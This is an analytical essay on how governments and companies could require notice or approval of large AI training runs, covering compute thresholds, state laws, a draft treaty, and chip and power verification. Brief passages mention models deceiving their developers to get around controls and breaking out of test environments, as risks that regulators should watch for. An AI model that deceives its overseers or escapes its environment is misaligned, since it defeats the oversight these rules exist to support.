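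Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Lawfare reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, and that start-ups dispute whether the cut-off spares them the burden.

The internal-use summaries come closest to covering training, because they can concern a model the public has never seen. An incident during training may also have to be reported, for instance if a model deceives its developers to get around their controls. But in both cases the state learns about a model that already exists, at least in part.

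New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's closely, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to register with a new state office, though registration doesn't cover what they intend to train. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the measures in all three states as transparency bills.

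The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game. His evidence is that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote one safety document for SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. This suggests that a state learns from the filing what the company is prepared to be held to, which may be less than what it does. Having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, because a company may reasonably promise less where a breach carries a fine.

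### Filing before launch in China

China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland. Poe Zhao, the founder of Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the company may need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch, depending on the service. In practice, filing works much more like approval than notice, because companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open the service.

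These rules set no compute threshold and don't require developers to announce a training run, but they do cover training once a company wants to launch. The provider has duties over its training data and how people labelled it, and the regulator can inspect the data and the algorithms. A developer who expects that inspection has a reason to keep good records from the start.

Zhao also described a newer document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. It warns of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. The framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe a training run.

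China's approach, like the EU's, can fail to cover a model kept inside the laboratory. Zhao pointed to another gap with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Publishing the parameters may not clearly count as offering a service, and the developer can do little to withdraw copies once people have downloaded them.

The table compares the legal rules on what officials learn and what they can stop.

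| Rule | Threshold | What companies report | To whom | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Current and planned training | Federal government | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Large models, often before the main run | European Commission | Sale in the EU |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, releases and incidents | The public and state offices | Nothing, though companies risk fines |
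| China | None | Public services before launch | Government regulators | Launch to the public |

None of these rules requires permission to begin a training run. Where officials have a veto, it applies to the sale or launch of the finished model. Only the American order and the EU Act require notice of a planned run, and the American order is no longer in force.

### Notice and prohibition in the investment rules

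American rules on investment in China require notice above one compute threshold and ban investment above a higher one. The Treasury's regulations, in force since 2 January 2025, cover American investment in companies from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. If such a company develops a model using more than 10²³ operations, an American who buys a stake must notify the Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes. Above 10²⁵ operations, Americans may not invest. The ban starts at 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and at any size for models built for certain military or surveillance uses.

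If a Chinese developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An American fund may invest in that developer but must then send a notice. If the developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and the same data, the total rises to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the fund may not invest. The EU would require only a notice for a model of that size.

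The rules restrict only the American investor, so the Chinese company may still train either model with money from elsewhere. The investor sends the notice after the deal, which is later than any notice in the earlier cases. The Treasury can therefore use it to learn where American money goes, but not to question a deal beforehand. Investments above the higher threshold are banned, but the Treasury can exempt one if it is in the national interest, so the ban occasionally works as an approval rule.

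The investor has to rely largely on the developer's own figures. A company that wants American money loses little by truthfully reporting a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but it would lose the investment by reporting one of 1.1 × 10²⁵. It therefore has a reason to plan a slightly smaller run or to leave some stages out of the count. Germany had a similar reason to understate the Bismarck's weight. If a government applied this design directly to training runs, requiring notice for large runs and approval for the largest, the reported figures would probably be least reliable just below the approval threshold.

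In December 2025 Congress put the investment programme into a statute and told the Treasury to write new regulations, so these figures may change.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump in which the companies promised more than American federal law requires. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour "during training and deployment" and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will then make its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

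The accord covers training but doesn't require companies to announce a run. Each company's reports go to its own board, not to the government or competitors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies are to develop the standards among themselves.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Helsinki Final Act was also voluntary, and its members later agreed to compulsory inspections. The accord leaves room for a similar change, since its text says that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. For now, an auditor who finds a dangerous run can tell the board, which can stop the run, but no one outside the company can.

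### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Spain's official at the Lake Lanoux works had a similar role.

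According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

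METR's staff can learn much more about a run than any government office does under present law, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR can't use the formula for training FLOP and would have to estimate the run's size from the number of chips and the training time. Anthropic also lists compute among the commercially sensitive facts that it can't share with everyone, so even a METR staff member who knows the size of a run may not be free to publish it.

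This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why governments resist inspectors, except that the companies are protecting trade secrets rather than military ones. Reuters had reported that week, and CNA repeated, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the talks. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the promised employee-like access, for the same reason. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so a company that dislikes a report can choose a gentler evaluator next time.

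Such evaluators have no power to stop a run. They can publish a warning, and the company then has to decide whether going ahead is worth the damage to its reputation. That pressure is probably stronger on a company that markets itself as careful.

### Amodei's proposed power to stop training

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable.

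No existing law in the table goes as far. Such a rule would still not require express approval, because a company could begin without waiting for an answer. An official who wanted to stop the run would have to act, as Southland must under a silence rule, but there would be no deadline after which the company was safe from an objection.

According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers to base this power on capability rather than a cap on computing. Models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety would be blocked, and a qualified agency would set the levels. The argument for this is that the number of operations used in training doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the models that a fixed threshold misses will be more capable each year. But nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain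 before its training has begun, while a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance. A regulator who wants notice before the start therefore needs a compute threshold or something like it, even if whether the run may continue later depends on capability.

The proposal would also make a company wait an initial 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help develop its successors, except in safety work. The agency could extend the wait, which is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build another. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

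Anthropic also announced that it had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). No American law required this announcement, which was in effect a public notice of a planned run. Anthropic gave the starting month but not the size of the run, and said it would postpone the run again if its safeguards were not ready by then.

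## A draft treaty that requires approval of AI training runs

Amodei wants national regulators to be able to stop a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the full text of a draft treaty, with a commentary. The treaty would let foreign inspectors stop a run, and would ban the largest runs. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of very capable AI.

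The agreement is meant to postpone artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The idea of a global limit on training is older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

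A closely related draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two drafts set the same limits on training but differ on who must approve a run and what happens if nobody answers.

### The limits

Both drafts sort runs by size, which a developer can estimate in advance from the numbers of parameters and tokens.

| Size of the run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
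| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens: 6 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start, then approval | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens: 8.4 × 10²² |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The run with 70 billion parameters uses more than six times the compute limit. Its developer could bring it just under the limit by keeping the model the same size and cutting the training data to 2.3 trillion tokens. The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU requires notice, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times the ban's limit.

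The lower threshold is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP. Any larger group of chips would have to move to a declared site that inspectors can visit. A hidden group of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or five years at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed.

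The limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model, is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. The agreement also counts any training of a model that existed before it took effect as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop people from changing them much. A developer would need approval to train the largest Llama 3.1 model on more than about 4 billion additional tokens, and the ban would apply at about 41 billion.

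Article IV, which sets these limits, does not state whether several runs on the same model count together, as training stages do under the EU and Californian rules. If runs count separately, a developer could split post-training into many runs below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors at the site might notice the pattern, but the developer could argue that each run was too small to need approval.

### From a report to a permission

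Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty requires governments to "report" middle-tier training runs before they begin. The attached conditions make this an approval rule, although the word "report" suggests only a duty of notice.

Suppose a company wants to train the model with 7 billion parameters, and its government reports the run to a new International Superintelligence Agency on 1 March. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved and training can begin on 31 March. The run itself would take less than two and a half days on 1,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent of full speed.

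The agency can avoid this deadline by giving notice that it needs more time, and it can do so as often as it likes. The government can appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council against an excessive delay, but nothing in the article lets the run begin in the meantime. The UN committee on the Central African Republic normally had to resolve a hold within six months, and the group that reviewed Iran's nuclear purchases could take only ten extra working days. The draft treaty sets no such limit, so its silence rule protects a developer only if the agency sends no reply by the deadline.

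The article lets the agency refuse a run if its staff did not get enough access to the data, but it doesn't say outright that the agency may refuse for other reasons. Still, a rule that silence "constitutes approval" makes little sense unless the run needs approval. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators would not read a veto into a text that mentioned only notice, so a state would have trouble using their reasoning against this article, which mentions approval.

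After approving a run, the agency can still ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so a problem in one company's model could stop similar training in every member country.

The November 2025 paper drops the silence rule. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The commentary at one point describes the middle tier as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft, since the version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference requires approval for these runs.

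The wider institutions differ too, as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a middle-tier run | An international agency | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| If nobody answers | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the time | No approval |
| Executive Council | 15 states, with most decisions by majority | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
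| Who learns about a declared run | The agency, and other members if it finds a violation | A technical body, the United States and China |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and a chance for the agency to observe | 14 days' notice and approval |

The paper therefore requires approval instead of notice for chip transfers as well, and it replaces a broad council with two governments that can each block a decision.

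### Finding hidden runs

A veto gives developers a reason to hide their runs, so the agreement would have to make hiding them very risky. Members would have 120 days to bring their large groups of chips to declared sites, and would then update a register of these chips at least every 90 days. Inspectors could use cameras, measure the sites' power use and rerun some of the reported work to check whether the results match.

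The website's draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites, and a state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A majority of the council has to approve each inspection, and a country may receive up to 20 a year, compared with three under the Vienna Document. But the inspected state must approve each member of the team, so it could still delay an inspection by objecting to them.

Penalties for a breach range from sanctions to, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. The draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits of Article IV is aimed at superintelligence. On a broad reading, this presumption could cover an unreported run with 7 billion parameters, although the authors consider such small models harmless so far. The draft requires any forceful response to be necessary and proportionate. A military strike over a run of that size would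 therefore be hard to justify, and a developer might not take the threat seriously.

### The case for a veto

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. Penalties after such a disaster would come too late, because nobody could repair the harm in the way that France could pay Spain for missing water.

The draft treaty also intervenes before training because a finished model is harder to control. If a dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor its use as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks. Nobody can reliably predict how much training would make a model dangerous, so the draft sets the ban well below the level its authors expect to be dangerous. On this reasoning, notice is too weak because the state that wants the model still decides whether to train it. Other states would know a dangerous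 run was coming but might have no way to stop it short of sanctions or force.

Their other main reason is distrust. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Each country would therefore send its own inspectors and have its own say over training runs.

But distrust is mainly a reason for inspection, which Spain had at Lake Lanoux without a veto.

The danger of irreversible harm is a better argument for the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP than for requiring approval below it. According to the paper, models below the ban would not be dangerous if trained with the methods of 2025. The paper proposes controlling them mainly because methods improve. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, the run of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP could produce a model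 as capable as one that now takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴, more than twice the ban's threshold. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

The agreement therefore bans research into more efficient training, and inspectors read the code partly to check for violations. They could enforce the ban with a right to inspect and a power to stop only those runs that use unapproved methods. A general right to refuse runs is broader than enforcing the ban requires, but it would let inspectors stop a run they suspected was dangerous, even if they could not prove it.

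### Objections and the authors' replies

#### States may refuse to join

Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. They also point out that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But the signatures did not require any government to give anything up, and the White House accord a year later put no limit on training.

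The treaty would need more than a few willing countries. The paper estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and might use force against one that tried to build superintelligence. The naval powers of 1936 had no comparable response to Japan's absence from their treaty. But a threat to strike a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe, so the threat of force would be weakest against some of the countries most able to build superintelligence.

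Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, a state that leaves the treaty must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips, and other states would still be allowed to use force to stop it building superintelligence. These terms would discourage members from leaving, but a government might be slower to join if it knew it could not keep its chips after leaving.

#### Refusals may be political

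The paper's Article IV sets no deadline for the two inspectors and doesn't require them to give reasons. An American inspector could block a harmless Chinese model to protect an American company, or delay it during an unrelated trade dispute. France's objections to Russian weapons for the Central African Republic show how hard it can be to separate a safety concern from a rivalry.

The authors defend a small council by arguing that the agreement is easier to change if fewer governments have to consent. They also answer the wider charge that their plan could help authoritarian governments, arguing that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse. The plan allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but any council member can veto an exemption.

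The United States and China would have some reason to treat each other fairly, because an unfair refusal would invite one in return. A Brazilian company would have less protection, because Brazil would have no American or Chinese runs to refuse. The website's draft would spread control among 15 governments, making it harder for any one of them to use the agency against a rival.

#### Inspectors would see valuable secrets

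Training code and data are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and the authors list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Under their rules, staff would view the data under supervision, with a record of who saw what, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. A skilled engineer could still remember a clever method. The list of approved techniques should reduce this risk, because a run that uses only listed methods has fewer secrets in its code. The data could still be valuable, however.

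In the If Anyone Builds It website's draft, the agency keeps reported runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and *Article XIII* denies members access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The paper's version is less secret, because the United States and China would receive information about every reported run so that each can check for itself. Checking would therefore expose information about other countries' runs, which is the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe with weapons inspections. The exposure would also be uneven, because the paper's Article IV doesn't give other countries the same information about American and Chinese runs.

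#### Compute is an imperfect measure of danger

The treaty's drafters agree with their critics that limits based on capability would be better, a preference Amodei shares. The draft limits compute instead because a developer can count it before training. If methods improve despite the research ban and delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

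Relying on compute means the treaty also needs the research ban, which is a serious drawback. The paper calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". It proposes checking compliance through interviews, informants and intelligence work, and describes this as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The website's draft would also let the agency monitor where some former AI researchers live and work. A rule that only required notice of large runs would miss smaller, more efficient ones, but it would not need this surveillance to achieve its purpose.

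The authors also concede that a limit on training works less well if models improve by using more computing power while running. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. Models now do more of that work, so an agreement signed today would probably also have to control how people use existing models, which the authors expected to be harder than controlling training.

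### Belfield's national approvals

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would leave the decision on each run to national regulators. His proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with a duty to tell the government about planned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. As the risks grow, regulators could ask for a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and later require their approval before it starts. He compares this approval to the permission scientists need for some dangerous biological experiments and companies need for rocket launches.

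Neither the 7-billion-parameter run nor the 70-billion-parameter one would reach his threshold, which he expects to rise over time. A French company would reach it by training a 405-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A French regulator would therefore decide whether that run could start.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would help countries agree on common standards and check whether they met them. It would examine companies and data centres as well as France's laws. The agency might begin by comparing published documents, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually send auditors. It could not veto an individual project, just as the IAEA cannot veto Iran's plants. But under a separate agreement, France could lose the right to import the most advanced chips if its system fell short.

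The threat could work because so few companies make these chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear goods. The threat would matter less to a country if it could make its own advanced chips, or if developers found ways to train leading models with much less computing.

A company would also have less to fear from foreign rivals, because its own government would decide whether to approve its runs, and its most sensitive documents could stay in the country. But that government would probably favor its own companies, and may approve their runs too easily if it wants them to win. The agency might discover this only after training had finished, and cutting off the country's chip supply would then punish the whole country without removing the model.

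Belfield wrote his plan in September 2024, before Trump revoked the American order on reporting planned runs. The United States would now have to restore reporting, the first step of the plan, before it could move to the second.

Belfield and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team disagree most about whether a regulator could tell which of the largest runs are safe. Belfield wants frontier development to continue, and expects tests and safety arguments to improve enough for regulators to judge it. Scher and colleagues respond to such plans by arguing that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, a careful regulator would have to refuse every frontier run, and national approval would become a ban wherever governments applied it honestly.

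## How an international notice of large training runs could work

Belfield would let each government decide whether a large run on its territory may start. Other governments would still want to know about the run in advance, and they could receive a notice that gives them no power to stop it.

Suppose a company in Northland plans to train a model with 405 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It will use 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. Northland and Southland have agreed to tell each other about runs of this size.

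The table gives the terms of their imaginary agreement. Some are copied from existing rules or published proposals, and the rest are invented to fill the gaps.

| Part | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all stages of training | The revoked American order and California's law |
| Yearly change | Threshold falls to a third each January unless both states choose another figure | Invented |
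| Full report | To the national authority, 60 days before the start | Belfield proposes reports on planned runs; the 60 days are invented |
| Short notice | To the other state, 14 days before the start | Invented, on the pattern of missile launch notices |
| Channel | Direct line between two duty offices, which confirm receipt within 24 hours | The nuclear risk reduction centres; the confirmation is invented |
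| Questions | Answer due in 48 hours, with no further delay to the run | The Vienna Document's deadline; the rest is invented |
| Checks | A register of chips, and four site visits a year that the host may not refuse | The draft treaty has a register and visits; the number is invented |
| Power to stop the run | The national authority only | Belfield and Amodei |
| Missing or false notice | Extra visits, and fines for the company | Fines as in the EU; the extra visits are invented |

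### The threshold and the waiting period

The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a company could match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slower rate, or 2.8 × 10²² FLOP at the faster one. Sixteen of the chips in the example could deliver the smaller amount in about seven weeks. No system of notices could keep up with the faster rate, because governments would have to track almost every small group of chips.

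Any participant in the Vienna Document can block a lower threshold by withholding its agreement. Under the automatic cut, the threshold would keep falling even if a government withheld its agreement. But both governments would receive more notices every year, many of them about harmless models, and might read them less carefully.

European armies give 42 days' notice of an exercise. A 42-day wait would be a week longer than the training run itself, and faster chips will shorten such runs further. If the chips stood idle at a cost of $2 an hour each (an invented price), 42 days would cost about $200 million and 14 days about $67 million, though a company can avoid much of this by giving notice early or renting out the chips in the meantime. Southland's answer can't stop the run, so a long wait gains it little. In two weeks it can ask several questions and get replies.

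The state where the chips are should send the notice, because its officials can enter the building. This state may not be the developer's home state, since companies can rent chips abroad and use them remotely. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times (2026), but rented chips will remain common elsewhere. If a Southland company trains on chips in Northland, Northland could send the notice and Southland could confirm it. If a run uses chips in several countries, each country would have to report it once the run's total passed the threshold, even if that country's share was small.

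### The full report and the short notice

The company sends its full report to Northland's authority on 31 January. Northland sends the short notice to Southland on 18 March, and the run starts on 1 April.

| Item | Full report to Northland's authority | Short notice to Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The company and the manager responsible | A notice number |
| Size | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from 405 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens | Between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
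| Where | Address, with the type and serial numbers of 100,000 chips | Code of a site on a list that both governments hold |
| When | 1 April to about 5 May | Start between 1 and 30 April, end by 15 June |
| Later plans | Further training of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then use by the company's own researchers | "Further training planned: yes" |
| Safety | Tests at four checkpoints, results that would pause the run, protections against theft | Statement that the authority holds a full report, and whether it can pause the run |
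| Contact | An engineer who can switch off the chips | A duty officer, day and night |
| Proof | The report and a long random number | A fingerprint of both |

The fingerprint in the last row, a standard tool of cryptography, is a short string of characters that a computer produces from the report and the random number. If anyone changes a word of the report, the computer produces a different string. Nobody can work back from the string to the report, so Southland learns nothing about the model from the fingerprint. If the two states later argue about the size of the run, Northland can show the original report to an agreed inspector, who checks that it produces the same string. This proves that nobody rewrote the report afterwards, but a report that was false from the start would also pass.

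Southland promises to show the notice only to officials who need it, and not to its own AI companies. Northland can't check whether Southland keeps this promise and should assume that some notices will leak. This is the best reason to keep them short. Using a site code instead of an address prevents a leaked notice from directly revealing the building's location to thieves.

For a military site, Northland could leave out the code, much as the 1988 missile agreement lets a country report a submarine's launch area as a quarter of an ocean. Southland would then know that a run was coming but not which site to visit.

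### Questions, silence and false notices

Southland may ask whether the run has begun or ended, whether its size or dates have changed, and how Northland explains anything that doesn't fit the notice. It may not ask about training methods or data. The run can start on 1 April even if Southland is dissatisfied with the replies.

Russia's silence in February 2022 was weak evidence of an invasion partly because Russia had stayed silent before. Northland and Southland could avoid this problem by asking each other one standard question after every notice, so that a refusal to answer would stand out. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related argument that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

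If Southland doesn't reply to the notice, the run goes ahead. But Southland's silence doesn't count as consent, so it can still complain if the run causes harm. If Northland doesn't answer a question within 48 hours, Southland can call a meeting and use one of its four visits.

A missing or false notice calls for a heavier response. Each proven failure gives Southland two extra visits the following year, which makes the next false notice easier to catch. Southland keeps sending its own notices, because both states would know less if it stopped in retaliation. Northland's authority also fines the company, unless the company corrects an honest mistake within a week of finding it. If the government itself wrote the false notice, a fine does nothing, and Southland would have to rely on publicity, sanctions and its own precautions.

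### The power to stop a run

Northland's authority is in a better position than Southland to stop a dangerous run. It has the full report, it can question the engineers, and it can order the company to switch off the chips within hours. It also has no reason to block the run just to help a Southland competitor.

In the example, the authority has 30 days from the full report to object. If it has not objected by 2 March, the company may go ahead. The authority can still pause the run if a checkpoint test gives one of the results listed in the report, or if the model causes a serious incident.

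Like a foreign veto, this power gives the company a reason to hide its run or understate its size. But a government can find out more at home than abroad, because it can search offices, demand electricity bills and protect employees who report their employer. As in Belfield's plan, a bigger danger is that Northland favours its own company. If the government runs the project itself, the authority will be judging the government it works for. This case is not far-fetched, since Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for a future in which states take part in the major AI projects.

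A national power to stop training runs is worth having, but notice between states should not depend on it. Countries without such a law could then join immediately, and Southland would get its warning no matter how lenient Northland's authority was.

### What others can check

Satellites can detect a missile launch, but nothing visible has to change when a training run starts. The building where it takes place may already have been working at full load for months, and the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Discovering a run after it ends is also less useful, because the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

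Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and developers are getting better at linking many small sites into one run. The table draws mainly on their November 2024 review, so some of the methods may have advanced since then.

| Method | What it shows | What it can miss | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips a buyer received | Smuggled and resold chips | Feasible, if chipmakers cooperate |
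| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are at a site and stay there | What the chips are computing | Ready, if the state gives access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | A chip whose secret key someone has stolen | Needs new or added hardware with better security |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small or hidden sites, and all activity indoors | Ready |
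| Power readings | How hard a site is working | Whether it is training or serving customers | Meters are ready; telling the work apart is difficult |
| Repeating part of the recorded work | Whether those records are genuine | Work that the company never recorded | Needs a data centre that both states trust |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train one large model together | Training inside a single group | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
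| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, intentions and secret projects | Anything the staff don't know or won't tell | Ready |

In April, Southland's inspectors could count the chips, compare a sample of serial numbers with the register and read the power meters. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need very roughly 140 megawatts with their servers and cooling. If the meters show that load, the declared run is plausible. The chip count also limits the run's size, because even at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 35 days.

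Inspectors can't tell from the meters what the site is doing, especially if the company runs extra work to disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would have a better chance if they could see the code for a short time, because they could then learn what known jobs look like on a meter.

Inspectors would learn more by counting chip-hours. Each chip in the example delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours. The site provides 216 million in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 202 million of those hours, the other 14 million are too few for a hidden run of that size. But five sites like this would together have 70 million unconfirmed chip-hours, just enough for one such run if the sites could work together without losing efficiency.

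Confirming the records is the hard part. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work, as under the draft treaty, but the company would have to send its code to a data centre that both states trusted. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways around this:

- **Limits on data flow.** Engineers could wire 128 chips closely together and allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still answer customers' questions in text, but couldn't exchange the much larger updates that chips send one another during training.
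- **Sealed processors.** A tamper-proof processor beside each chip could save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work, without showing the contents to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

Neither helps with chips that Southland doesn't know about. Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips before an agreement begins, or keep them in military data centres that they won't open to inspectors. A hidden site with 10,000 of the chips in the example would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 5,000 would need about 19 months. Intelligence services and whistleblowers would have that long to discover the site. A government could shorten the run by linking 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, but someone might notice the traffic between them.

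With current methods, Southland would have a fair chance of noticing an undeclared run by a large company at a known site, but it could easily miss one that a government had spread across military sites.

### Training and use after the first run

The notice covers a 35-day run, but much of the danger may come later. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run. If one copy needed eight chips, the company could run 12,500 copies on its own site from early May. It could use them for AI research or let them spend longer on each problem, and both can increase what the company can do without another large run.

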